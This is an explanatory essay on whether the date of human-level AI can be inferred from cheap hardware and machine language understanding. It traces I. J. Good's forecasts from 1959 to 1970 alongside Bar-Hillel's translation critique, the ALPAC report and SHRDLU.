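# Can the date of human-level AI be inferred from cheap computing and the understanding of language?

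## What do these forecasts infer, and from what?

In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), the British statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine far cleverer than any human being would arrive around 1994, give or take ten years. He relied on an argument that he had already published. Good had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park and then on the design of early computers at the University of Manchester. Muehlhauser went back to the original text of many early predictions for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), and gives Good's wording as "c. 1994 ± 10".

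Good argued across several papers that before human-level AI could arrive, computing had to become cheap enough to match a brain and machines had to learn to handle ordinary language. Other forecasters have since dated human-level AI in a similar way, often from the cost of computing alone.

### The terms

Good compared brains and machines by the number of neurons in one, the number of electronic components in the other, and the cost per component. A neuron is a nerve cell. It collects signals from other neurons through branching fibres called dendrites and sends out a pulse when those signals are strong enough. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. An electronic component is a working part of a circuit. The most important one here is the transistor, which can act as a switch.

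Later forecasters mostly estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does (a brain estimate), then look for the year when a machine that fast becomes affordable. The common unit is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part.

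Moore's law is the observation, which the engineer Gordon Moore first published in 1965, that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, about every two years in the best-known version. Forecasters often use the name loosely for the falling price of computing, but they need to know price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), mentions a machine that the US government had ordered for $94 million. It was capable of three trillion operations per second, or about 32,000 per second for each dollar. If price-performance doubles every two years, a machine of the same speed costs $47 million after two years and about $3 million after ten.

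Human-level AI means a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work a human can. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, use "AI" in nearly this sense, for a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a human's. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good described a more capable machine, an ultraintelligent one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. A machine that matched a competent professional in every intellectual task would be human-level AI but would fall well short of Good's definition.

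Good thought the gap between human-level AI and ultraintelligence was fairly small. He granted that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical to build, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. On that view, the two would arrive at nearly the same time, so 1994 can serve as his approximate date for human-level AI. Strictly, it is a latest date, because an ultraintelligent machine would also meet the standard for human-level AI. The same substitution would be less accurate for a forecaster who expects decades between the two.

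The same difficulty arises whenever anyone compares forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from the literature. Some concerned machines below human level, and others concerned machines above it. When a forecaster gave no other date, Armstrong, who sorted the predictions, used that date unadjusted. He found few forecasts of either kind, and about as many of one as of the other, so the errors should roughly cancel across the collection, although any single date could still be wrong.

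### The rule

Written out as a rule, the inference is short:

**date of human-level AI = the later of (date of cheap enough hardware, date of language understanding) + lag**

The rule takes the later date because a machine that depends on both conditions can't be built until both are met. The lag is the time from then until human-level AI arrives, and it covers whatever work remains.

The rule combines claims that Good made in different places. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he estimated the cost of the machine from the number of neurons in the human cortex and the speed of future components. He also thought that how far the applications of computers could spread depended largely on whether people could program a computer in ordinary typed language. Three years later he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would need great facility with language whatever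 its design. None of these claims yields a year by itself. In 1962 Good guessed the year would be 1978, "for what it is worth", and the neuron count he gave next was a reason for the cost, not the year. Armstrong and Sotala place that forecast among those that rest simply on the forecaster's feelings, which seems a fair description of the 1962 date.

To illustrate the rule, suppose a town cannot open a new hospital until a road and a power line reach the site. The road is due in 2030 and the power line in 2034. These dates establish only that the hospital cannot open before 2034. If the town then needs one year to hire doctors and install equipment, the hospital opens in 2035. If few doctors want to live there, it may open in 2050, or never. To predict the opening year, the town also has to know something about hiring, which the road and power schedules don't cover.

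The two conditions also affect the opening date differently. Finishing the road two years early would not bring the opening forward, but any delay to the power line could delay it. Similarly, a forecaster who dates human-level AI from the price of computing alone assumes that language understanding will arrive no later than the hardware, or that the lag already allows for a later arrival.

Uncertainty about the dates makes the expected date for having both a little later. Suppose the road and the power line are each equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2034, independently of each other. The average date for each is 2032. But the site has both in 2030 only if both projects finish early, and the chance of that is one in four. Otherwise the town waits until 2034. The average date for having both is therefore 2033. A planner who takes a best guess for each project and then picks the later one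 will tend to guess too early, even before adding a lag.

The effect shrinks if the two projects tend to run early or late together, as they might if one contractor handled both. Something similar could be true of AI. In 1965, Good expected that a large artificial neural network (a machine built from many simple units linked roughly as neurons are) could learn the meanings of words through reward and punishment, much as a child does, without its builders first solving every problem about meaning. If he was right, cheap hardware would help produce language understanding, and the rule would come close to forecasting when hardware becomes cheap and adding a lag.

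Some terms of the rule are also easier to forecast than others. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by grind, which takes a lot of work and money, from progress by insight, which takes new and unexpected ideas. People are fairly good at forecasting grind. Moore's law is an extreme example, since the efforts of a great many engineers average out to a steady curve. Insight is harder to forecast. Mathematicians can state exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must show, but they seldom try to predict when someone will find one. Cheap hardware is largely a product of grind, while language understanding and the work inside the lag may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. If they do, the date of human-level AI remains about as uncertain as before, even with a precise date for the hardware.

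### Three ways to read the conditions

How much we can infer from the rule depends on how cheap computing and the understanding of language relate to human-level AI. They may be necessary or sufficient for it, or their arrival may only be a sign that it is near.

If the conditions are necessary, human-level AI cannot exist until both hold, so the rule gives an earliest date, as with the hospital. Good clearly thought that understanding language was necessary. He was less sure that a machine would need to match the brain's raw activity. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain presumably has spare capacity to compensate, so Good allowed that a computer with reliable components might need far fewer operations per second.

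The language condition is necessary almost by definition, because a machine that does the full range of intellectual work has to be able to read a report and follow an instruction. But this implies only that language understanding comes no later than human-level AI. If machines acquire the last part of language understanding only when they reach human level, the condition gives no advance notice. A forecaster needs some recognisable level of language ability that comes earlier. Good's candidate in 1962 was nearly perfect machine translation. He thought that people would be able to program computers effectively in ordinary language if and only if such translation became possible.

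If the conditions are sufficient, human-level AI will follow within a limited time once both hold. This is a much stronger claim, and a forecaster needs it to infer a date by which the machine will exist. The best-known objection to relying on the hardware condition alone comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Muehlhauser quotes him as writing in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. Armstrong and Sotala make a similar complaint about forecasts they call the "Moore's law hence AI" type. Such a forecast holds only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed, and they find that this step is often missing. Adding the language condition partly answers the complaint, because understanding language is one large thing that cheap computing might fail to supply, but it does not show that there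 are no others.

The third possibility is weaker than either. Perhaps the two conditions tend to appear at around the same time as human-level AI because one long expansion of electronics, research and investment drives all three, and neither condition holds up human-level AI or brings it about. Armstrong and Sotala would call this a non-causal model, meaning one that extends a pattern into the future without identifying what produces it. The lag could then be long, short or even negative, with human-level AI arriving before one of its supposed signs.

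### What would test each reading

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, advise restating a forecast as a claim that evidence could falsify, then looking for its hidden assumptions. For cheap computing and the understanding of language, this means setting thresholds in advance: an estimate of the brain's computing power, a level of language ability, and a budget.

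The date when a machine becomes affordable depends on the buyer's budget. If price-performance doubles every two years, a university department with a thousandth of a government's budget waits about twenty years longer to afford the same machine. In 1965, Good doubted that backers would put up more than a "millikeynes", or about £100 million. This was his joking unit for a thousandth of what one estimate said the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world.

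Once the thresholds are fixed, a single human-level machine that runs on much less computing power than the brain estimate would refute the claim that the hardware is necessary. The estimate has to stay fixed too, because a forecaster who lowers it afterwards can never be wrong. Language allows no such counterexample, because human-level AI by definition includes understanding language. It is still an open question whether the chosen level of language ability comes before human-level AI, and by how long. Years in which neither condition is met and no human-level machine exists are weak evidence that the conditions are necessary, because we would expect such years on almost any view.

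To test whether the two conditions are sufficient, a forecaster has to add a deadline, because otherwise defenders of the claim can always ask for more time. Suppose the forecaster predicts human-level AI within ten years of the day when both conditions hold. If the ten years pass without it, the prediction is false, and either the deadline was too short or the conditions left something out. Success within the deadline would support the claim that the conditions are sufficient but not prove it, since some third development might have been responsible.

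The claim that the conditions are only a sign is harder to test, because a sign's reliability has to be judged over many cases and human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. Researchers could instead look at separate skills, estimate the computing power each one requires, and check whether machines acquired each skill about the same length of time after that much computing became cheap. Similar delays would support using hardware as a sign, while widely varying delays would count against it.

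Armstrong and colleagues also suggest testing such patterns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have held. They find Moore's law hard to break in this way as long as technological civilisation endures, and perhaps a free market too. The link from cheap chips to human-level AI looks more fragile. If a craze for computer games had made chips cheap ten years sooner, but no more people had worked on AI, the hardware date would have come ten years earlier, but it is far from obvious that human-level AI would have too. Anyone who treats cheap hardware as a sign of human-level AI therefore has to assume that AI research grows roughly in step with the chip industry, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

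## How did Good get from neurons and components to a date?

Between 1959 and 1965, Good published three papers in which he estimated how many neurons a brain has, what a comparable machine might cost and when someone might build it. He guessed the dates. To work them out from the cost, he would have had to say how fast component prices were falling, and he gave no such rate. He discussed neurons and components to explain why the machine would be expensive and why it might still be possible.

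### Twenty years and $100 million

Good made his earliest forecast in a lecture to IBM researchers in December 1958. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, so he expected the machine between 1972 and 1988, with 1978 as his central guess. The forecast assumed that someone would succeed within the next 100 years, which he thought "odds on", or more likely than not.

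Good's 1959 date for a "really useful" brain refers to nearly the same event as his later dates, although "really useful" sounds like a lower standard than human-level AI. He thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a critical size, and he expected machines to start designing better machines soon after that point.

In the lecture, Good used the number of neurons as an argument against success, because a machine with that many parts would be hard to build. He put the number at about 5 billion in the cerebral cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain), 10 billion in the whole brain and 100 billion in the whole nervous system. Each cortical neuron had between 20 and 80 dendrites. But he thought that in ten years electronic units might work perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, and more reliably, and that very small and inexpensive ones would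 exist. He also compared engineers with evolution, which is wasteful and blind but has had a very long time and a wide area to work in. He did not combine these considerations into a number.

Good's cost estimate was equally informal. He wrote that once someone had designed a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", people could use it to design a better one. That comes to one cent for each of the 10 billion neurons in a whole brain. Good did not explain how he arrived at the $100 million.

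Counting parts is only useful if someone can put them together, and Shannon objected that nobody would know how. Good had already suggested a solution in the lecture. Even identical twins have different fingerprints, and the cortex is much more complicated than a fingerprint, so he thought it reasonable to suppose that the brain's local wiring is largely random at birth. If so, engineers could copy the brain's structure without understanding it, by connecting a great many artificial neurons at random and letting training strengthen the useful connections. A large enough network would already contain every smaller network it would ever need.

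If this were right, the number and price of the parts would be the main obstacle, but the evidence for it in 1958 was thin. The best-known attempt was the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt wanted to train, rather than program, to sort shapes. Good reported that a perceptron seemed able to distinguish shapes in the left half of its field of view from shapes in the right half, and that it was rumoured to tell squares from circles. He found no proper report of the experiments, and Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his mathematical theorems about the design.

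Good guessed that the machine would be a general-purpose computer joined to partly random networks, with the computer handling the kinds of thinking that people had already analysed completely. A neuron count gives some indication of the size of the networks, but very little of the programs that would have to run alongside them.

### The lizard, the baby and 1978

By 1962, Good had a single year, 1978, and a range for the cost. Muehlhauser gives the cost as $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), which is a central estimate of about $500 million, within a factor of ten either way, or about $50 million to $5 billion.

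Good's reason for "so high a cost" was that the human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, which makes a trillion dendrites in all. At $500 million, the machine would cost five cents per neuron, or a twentieth of a cent per dendrite, although Good didn't break the sum down this way. He had put the number of cortical neurons at 5 billion in 1959, and he returned to that figure in 1965.

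He then added that he might have overestimated the cost, because future components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron. A fast component could in principle do the work of many neurons by handling them one after another. If it could replace a million of them, 10,000 components would be enough for the whole cortex. Good did not say how much he would lower his estimate to account for speed. Accounting for the full factor of a million would lower the exponent by 6, far more than the 1.0 he had allowed for error.

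Good based most of his cost argument on a comparison with animals. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, he wrote, but our ancestors had been human for only the last million years. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard, which is handicapped by a small brain. Engineers who did that could probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

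This step is why the price of components matters so much. If Good was right, research would bring the machine to the level of a lizard, and most of the remaining progress would come from buying more components. But he measured the difficulty of each stage by how long evolution took, and the two need not match. The changes of the last million years could be harder for an engineer to copy than many of the earlier ones. Good also mentioned in 1959 that a chimpanzee has almost as many cortical neurons as a human, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bigger brain accounts for most of the difference in intellect.

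Good considered whether size might stop helping. In a note, he suggested that a brain above a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, but he preferred simpler explanations, such as that a larger head would make a person top-heavy and that smaller neurons might interfere with one another. A machine does not have to carry its brain in a head, so on this view nothing would prevent engineers from making it bigger. In another note, he passed on R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments with small artificial networks may be very misleading about large ones. This was a problem for the lizard plan, which involved learning from something small and then scaling it up.

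The year 1978 is 20 years after Good's IBM lecture, so he may have kept his earlier guess. He expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for about eight years. Improvements in computers and in programming techniques were both speeding it up, and he thought programming was contributing more. If so, the price of hardware was not the main factor in the date.

As in 1959, Good allowed for failure. Machines might reach a ceiling and turn out to be "merely fantastically useful" for looking up information and similar work. But he believed it was "odds on", a phrase he had used before, that no such ceiling existed.

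### Ten dollars a neuron

Good finished a first draft of his next paper in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. In it, Good put a price on a single part. With a hundred billion dollars, he wrote, "we might be able to simulate all the neurons of a brain", at ten dollars per artificial neuron. The multiplication is simple:

10 billion neurons × $10 = $100 billion

Good's figure of 10 billion matches his 1959 estimate of the number of neurons in the whole brain. He said that the same money might also cover the neurons "of a whole man", but in 1959 he had put the whole nervous system at 100 billion neurons, which would cost $1 trillion at $10 each. He gave no source for the $10 price.

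Ten dollars per neuron is 200 times the five cents that follows from his 1962 estimate. The two figures probably refer to different times, although Good might instead have become much more pessimistic in two years. In 1962 he was estimating the cost of a machine he expected in 1978, while in the later paper he seems to have been asking what people could build straight away if they had the money.

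They did not have the money. Good thought the machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as Keynes had been, or a billion times the sum he hoped to raise, though he added that its value might turn out to be negative. Even so, the most he expected from backers was £100 million, a "millikeynes", and he thought that might be hard to raise "without first building the machine". He expected people and computers working closely together to achieve enough by about 1980 to encourage large grants.

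Good also returned to the question of whether a few fast components could replace many slow ones. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980. A neuron needs about a thousandth of a second to recover after firing, so it can fire at most about a thousand times per second. The computer would therefore be about a million times faster than a neuron. But the cortex has about 5 billion neurons, and they work at the same time. A machine that handled one neuron at a time would still be 5,000 times too slow to keep up with all of them firing at their fastest. It would fall much further behind if it also had to deal separately with the synapses on each neuron, which number in the thousands and which P. Mueller had recently suggested could number 300,000.

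Based on such numbers, Good thought it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of its parts working at once. He was not certain, because reliable components might need to do less work than neurons. But he disliked the waste of a machine in which most parts sit idle at any moment.

Good had another reason, which concerned memory. He estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers could already store that much without much difficulty. But they lacked the brain's ability to recall the right statement quickly. Good guessed that only a machine with millions of units working in parallel could compete with the brain at this. He suggested connecting the units by radio. Each artificial neuron might contain a tiny transmitter and receiver, though he did not say whether ten dollars would cover them. Two neurons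 would be connected when they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and training would improve the tuning.

All this made the cost depend more on the number of neurons, because an ultraparallel machine needs a great many parts however fast each one is. Good knew that the number was at best a rough guide to intelligence. He wrote, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!", citing an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people.

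Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but he gave no single year. He described his conclusions as primarily his own opinions.

### The move to 1994

Five years later Good again named a year, "c. 1994 ± 10", which Muehlhauser traces to page 69 of the 1970 paper. In the abstract, Good mentions an earlier argument for an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, presumably the one in the 1965 paper. Neither the abstract nor the longer passages in Muehlhauser's earlier history of the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), contain a neuron count or cost. The figures of ten dollars and 10 billion neurons come from the earlier papers, and nothing in the abstract or these passages shows that Good used them to reach 1994.

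Good used the history of computing to predict its future. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, starting with their prehistory, and judged that the last five had not yet arrived. This is a different kind of evidence from a price per neuron. A forecaster who knew how long each generation had lasted could estimate when the thirteenth would begin, but the abstract does not connect any generation with the ultraintelligent machine or with 1994.

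The dates moved as follows:

| Year of paper | Expected arrival | Range | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 (lecture in 1958) | 1978 | 1972 to 1988 | 20 |
| 1962 | 1978 | none given | 16 |
| 1965 | by the end of the century, "more probable than not" | none given | up to about 36 |
| 1970 | 1994 | 1984 to 2004 | 24 |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's expected date for the machine moved sixteen years later. He therefore expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1962, or even in 1958. His 1970 range excluded his original date of 1978 and overlapped his 1959 range by only about four years.

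Good's remark about funding suggests one possible reason for the change. If large grants were likely only after about 1980, nobody could have finished an expensive machine by 1978. A date of 1994 allows about fourteen years after the money arrives. This is a guess, but it fits what he wrote in 1965 better than the idea that he had recounted the neurons or found a new price for components.

In the 1970 paper, Good argued that people should consider the machine even if the chance of an early arrival was small, because the consequences would be enormous. He hoped that they would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, four years before the start of his range.

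### Turning a price into a year

The 1965 figures are detailed enough to show how a date could be calculated. Good did not make the calculation that follows, and its halving times are illustrative.

Suppose the machine costs $100 billion in 1964 and the budget is £100 million, or about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. The machine costs 357 times too much. If the price keeps halving, it has to halve about 8.5 times before the budget is enough, because 2 multiplied by itself 8.5 times is roughly 357. In general:

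**year = starting year + halving time × log₂(cost ÷ budget)**

The term log₂(cost ÷ budget) is the number of times the price must halve before the machine is affordable. If the price halves every two years, 8.5 halvings take 17 years and the date is 1981. If it halves every three and a half years, they take almost 30 years and the date is 1994.

The match with Good's forecast means very little, because three and a half years is just the halving time that gives 1994, and a different one would give 1985 or 2010. But the example does show how much the missing rate matters. With the same number of neurons, price per neuron and budget, changing the halving time from two years to three and a half moves the date by 13 years.

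Good never compared the prices in his two papers, but doing so gives a rough idea of how fast he might have expected them to fall. Suppose an artificial neuron cost ten dollars in 1964 and he expected it to cost five cents in 1978. The price would have to fall 200-fold in 14 years, or halve about every 1.8 years. That is a plausible rate for electronics, so the two papers may be less inconsistent than they look. But the cost in the 1962 paper was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, so the halving time could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.2 years.

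An error in the estimated cost has a fairly small effect on the date, because the cost halves repeatedly. If the machine is ten times as expensive, it takes only about 3.3 more halvings to become affordable (2^3.3 ≈ 10). The table shows when a budget of $280 million becomes enough for three starting costs.

| Cost in 1964 | Halvings needed | Price halves every 2 years | Price halves every 3.5 years |
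|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5.2 | 1974 | 1982 |
| $100 billion | 8.5 | 1981 | 1994 |
| $1 trillion | 11.8 | 1988 | 2005 |

A tenfold error in the cost moves the date by nearly 7 years if prices halve every two years, and by nearly 12 if they halve every three and a half. Good had allowed for an error of this size in 1962, but he gave 1978 without a range. A date calculated from the cost would have needed a range of at least several years either way.

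Errors of this size are easy to make. Muehlhauser gives a modern count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain, while Good and Shannon both used 10 billion. At ten dollars each, 86 billion neurons would cost $860 billion, which would delay the machine by about 6 or 11 years, depending on the halving time. Using Good's 1959 count for the whole nervous system would delay it slightly more. His guess that ultraintelligence would cost twice as much as ordinary human intellect adds only one more halving.

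The choice of what to count can affect the date much more than the number of neurons does. Good priced the machine by the neuron, but each neuron has thousands of synapses. If every synapse needed its own ten-dollar part, a thousand synapses per neuron would add about 10 halvings, or 20 years at the faster rate. Faster components would bring the date forward. If one component worked a million times as fast as a neuron and could replace a million of them, the machine would need about 20 fewer halvings. It was only 8.5 halvings short of the budget, so a machine made of such components would already be affordable, at about $100,000 with ten-dollar components. Good's judgement that the machine would have to be ultraparallel therefore has a larger effect on the date than any of his neuron counts.

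## Why was understanding language made a condition?

With enough cheap components, Good could have built an artificial brain, but it would have started with almost no knowledge. He planned to educate it partly by talking to it, and a machine that couldn't understand ordinary language would be very slow to teach, however many neurons it had.

### From programming to translation

In the early 1960s, people gave computers instructions in programming languages. Good noticed that programmers were combining elementary instructions into larger and more intuitive units, and that they could now change a program in minutes rather than weeks. He thought programming in ordinary typed language would become possible "if and only if" nearly perfect machine translation did.

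His reason was that both tasks depend on meaning. He agreed with Margaret Masterman, who ran the Cambridge Language Research Unit, that translation would require a deep analysis of problems of meaning. These problems involve reasoning by analogy, which programming languages barely require. Each instruction in a programming language has one fixed meaning, but when someone says in English that a price is climbing or an argument has a hole in it, the listener has to work out the comparison.

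Nearly perfect translation and programming in ordinary language may be less closely linked than "if and only if" implies. A translator can put "make this report shorter" into French without deciding which paragraphs to cut, but a computer following the instruction has to make that decision. Nearly perfect translation might therefore arrive well before such programming. Good also allowed that some translation might take little intelligence. He wrote that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, machines would still translate languages and write poetry at great speed, though mostly in an uninspired way.

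In 1965, Good gave two reasons that had less to do with programming. An instructor could teach the machine rapidly through language, and later the machine could teach the instructor. He also thought it very possible that natural language, or something closer to it than to formal logic, is an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. Without language, a machine could perhaps still learn slowly by trial and error, but if Good was right about imagination, it would never become a good scientist.

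### Meaning as a way to save memory

People often remember for years what a speaker meant but seldom remember the exact words. According to Good, this saves the brain a lot of storage. He compared the process to a communication line on which equipment receives a distorted pulse and passes on a clean one. Similarly, a listener hears a blurred sound, recognises a word and remembers the word instead of the sound. In the last step, the listener grasps the meaning of the whole sentence and discards the wording.

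To show how much this could save, Good supposed that people could express each idea in a hundred ways. A brain that stored meanings would need only one link between the idea that the bridge is closed and the idea that the bus will be late. If it stored wordings instead, it would have to link each of a hundred sentences about the bridge to each of a hundred sentences about the bus, which makes 10,000 links. For a million such pairs of ideas, it would need ten billion links instead of a million. Good called the number 100 "a pure guess", but even with only ten wordings per idea, storing meanings would cut the number of links a hundredfold.

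The saving matters mainly for long-term memory. Good cited experiments in which people repeated up to fifty words immediately after hearing them. They did about as well with nonsense as with sensible text if the nonsense followed the usual patterns of English closely enough.

This argument connects the language condition to the cost of hardware. If Good is right, the brain can manage with the neurons it has partly because it stores meanings. A machine that stored exact wording might need far more components to remember as much. So a forecaster who estimates the machine's size from the brain's assumes that the machine will handle meaning about as efficiently as a person does.

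### Learning meaning without a theory of it

Good thought that engineers could build a machine that grasped meaning without first explaining what meaning is. One way would be to invent a "canonical language", in which every statement has a single standard form. Two sentences with the same meaning would then reduce to the same form, so the machine could compare them directly. Good thought that this would go most of the way to perfect translation of technical literature. But he thought designing such a language would be extremely difficult, and perhaps logically impossible, or that it might require an ultraintelligent machine.

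Good preferred to let an artificial neural network learn. An educated person knows about 30,000 words, which form some 450 million pairs, and no practical sample of text is large enough to show how closely the words in every pair are related. But someone who has never come across "ferry" and "fare" together can still see that they are related, because "bus" and "fare" are, and ferries resemble buses. Good expected that a network could group similar words, such as "ferry" and "bus", based on the other words they occur with. Such a group might then become the concept of a vehicle, without any programmer having defined it.

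Good made this conditional on the builders choosing the network's parameters correctly and connecting it properly to its senses and means of acting. He called forming general concepts one of the most vital problems in the design, and he offered only a speculative theory of how it would happen. He was more confident that language was not the hardest part. A baby first becomes familiar with objects and sounds, and Good found this more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development. He concluded that most of the struggle would be building a machine as intelligent as an ape.

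### The box in the pen

Many of Good's contemporaries agreed that translation depends on meaning, but some of them drew a much gloomier conclusion. The best known was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. In 1952 he was probably the only person who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, according to his *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about $3 million a year. Many of these workers hoped for fully automatic translation as good as an experienced human translator's, but Bar-Hillel thought they would never achieve it.

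He set out his argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. A translator into most other languages has to choose between the two meanings, and any competent reader chooses the enclosure at once.

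Warren Weaver, a mathematician whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field of machine translation, argued that one could determine the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only for an intelligent reader. In his example, "The box was in the pen", the surrounding story doesn't mention size. The reader already knows that a toy box is larger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, but the computer lacks this knowledge. Counting which words tend to appear together doesn't solve the problem either. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will choose the writing tool correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrongly in "The inkstand was in the pen".

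When Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might do the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for making one do so.

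The example clearly shows that translation can require knowledge of the world. It does not show that machines can't acquire such knowledge, and present-day systems translate sentences of this kind. Nobody had a workable scheme, and from this Bar-Hillel concluded that no "imaginable program" would succeed. Good's network was at least a sketch of such a scheme, since it would learn about boxes and pens from experience. Bar-Hillel (1959) had also listed machines that learn to translate among the problems worth investigating.

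Other researchers shared much of his view. Oettinger (1963), who had worked on machine translation at Harvard, agreed with the main outlines of the critique. In the same year, Claude Shannon wrote, as quoted by Muehlhauser, that first-rate translation would need "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning" of the text. He thought this step formidable and expected it might take some time and significant innovation. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), Bar-Hillel wrote that translation generally requires a good amount of intelligence, whereas Good suggested that a modicum might be enough. The two may have had different standards of translation in mind.

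### The ALPAC report

In 1964, the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise three government agencies that were funding translation research. John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it, and Oettinger was a member. While the committee was at work, Pierce (1965) wrote that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and that "none is in immediate prospect". As evidence, he cited a project at Georgetown University. When its researchers tried to produce useful translations after eight years, they needed people to correct the output. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

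ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reached the same conclusion. Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996) explains that the committee treated translation as a practical service for the government and concentrated on Russian. The committee found about 500 translators in Washington looking for work and no vacant government posts. It also estimated that readers took twice as long over uncorrected machine output as over a good human translation. If more than 20 people were going to read a document, the extra reading time made the machine output more expensive than a human translation.

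These findings were a good reason to stop buying machine translation in 1966, but they are weak evidence of when machines might understand language. A committee could have reached the same conclusion about a fairly capable system if human translators had been cheap enough.

The report probably still delayed progress towards the language condition, because it affected how many people worked on the problem. Muehlhauser quotes a statement in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known textbook that the US government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Hutchins describes a less sudden change. Substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years, but one project continued until 1972 and another until 1975, while Georgetown had received nothing since 1963. He also doubts the committee's figure of $20 million for ten years of government spending on translation and related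 work. Much of that money seems to have gone on computer equipment, and he puts spending on the research itself nearer $12 million or $13 million.

ALPAC did want research on language to continue. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language using computers. He wanted much larger experiments because work with "miniature models of language" had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

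### A world of toy blocks

A few years later, the most admired language program in the world was SHRDLU, which used a miniature model. Terry Winograd wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1968 and 1970. A user typed English sentences about a simulated table holding coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and the program moved the objects with a simulated arm. It could find a block taller than the one it was holding and put that block in the box. It could usually work out what "it" referred to, ask which pyramid the user meant, and give its reason for an earlier move. The user could also define a new word, such as "steeple" for a certain kind of stack, and then ask for one.

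SHRDLU did what Bar-Hillel had thought hopeless, but only for one table of objects. The program combined grammar with knowledge of the objects and reasoning about them, so it could use facts that the user's sentence left out. Winograd could give it a complete encyclopedia of its world because that world contained only a handful of objects. The encyclopedia had nothing in it about toy boxes, children or ink.

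Adding more objects and words to SHRDLU would not have been enough for ordinary conversation, because each new subject brings its own facts, and the facts about one subject affect the meaning of sentences about another. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who judged that the methods behind AI experiments of this period were useful only for "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas". SHRDLU's conversations were very impressive, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have told from them how far away ordinary conversation was.

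### A condition without a unit

Forecasters can calculate how far the price of a component still has to fall, but they have no unit for language understanding that would let them say a machine has, for example, a two-hundredth of what it needs.

In 1959, Good had tried to define understanding for machines as the "adequate symbolizing, or coding, or classification" of a class of stimuli. By this definition, a machine understands what it sees if it sorts the stimuli into suitable categories. But someone still has to decide when the categories are adequate. Good knew how to measure improvement when the data fell into neat clusters, but he admitted that this was not easy for more general kinds of stimuli.

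Bar-Hillel warned that the share of words a program translates correctly, which a forecaster could measure instead, is misleading. A program might reduce the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty and appear nearly finished. But those eighty could come from four words that still have three possible meanings each, and those four may be the hardest to translate. He called this mistake the "80% fallacy", borrowing a phrase other researchers had used for a similar case.

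The fallacy can make a predicted date much too early. Suppose researchers solve 80% of the problem in eight years. At the same rate, they would finish in two more years. But if the last 20% takes four times as much effort as the first 80%, they would need another 32 years. Bar-Hillel expected the remaining effort to be "many, many times" the effort already spent, and thought a few per cent would never be solved.

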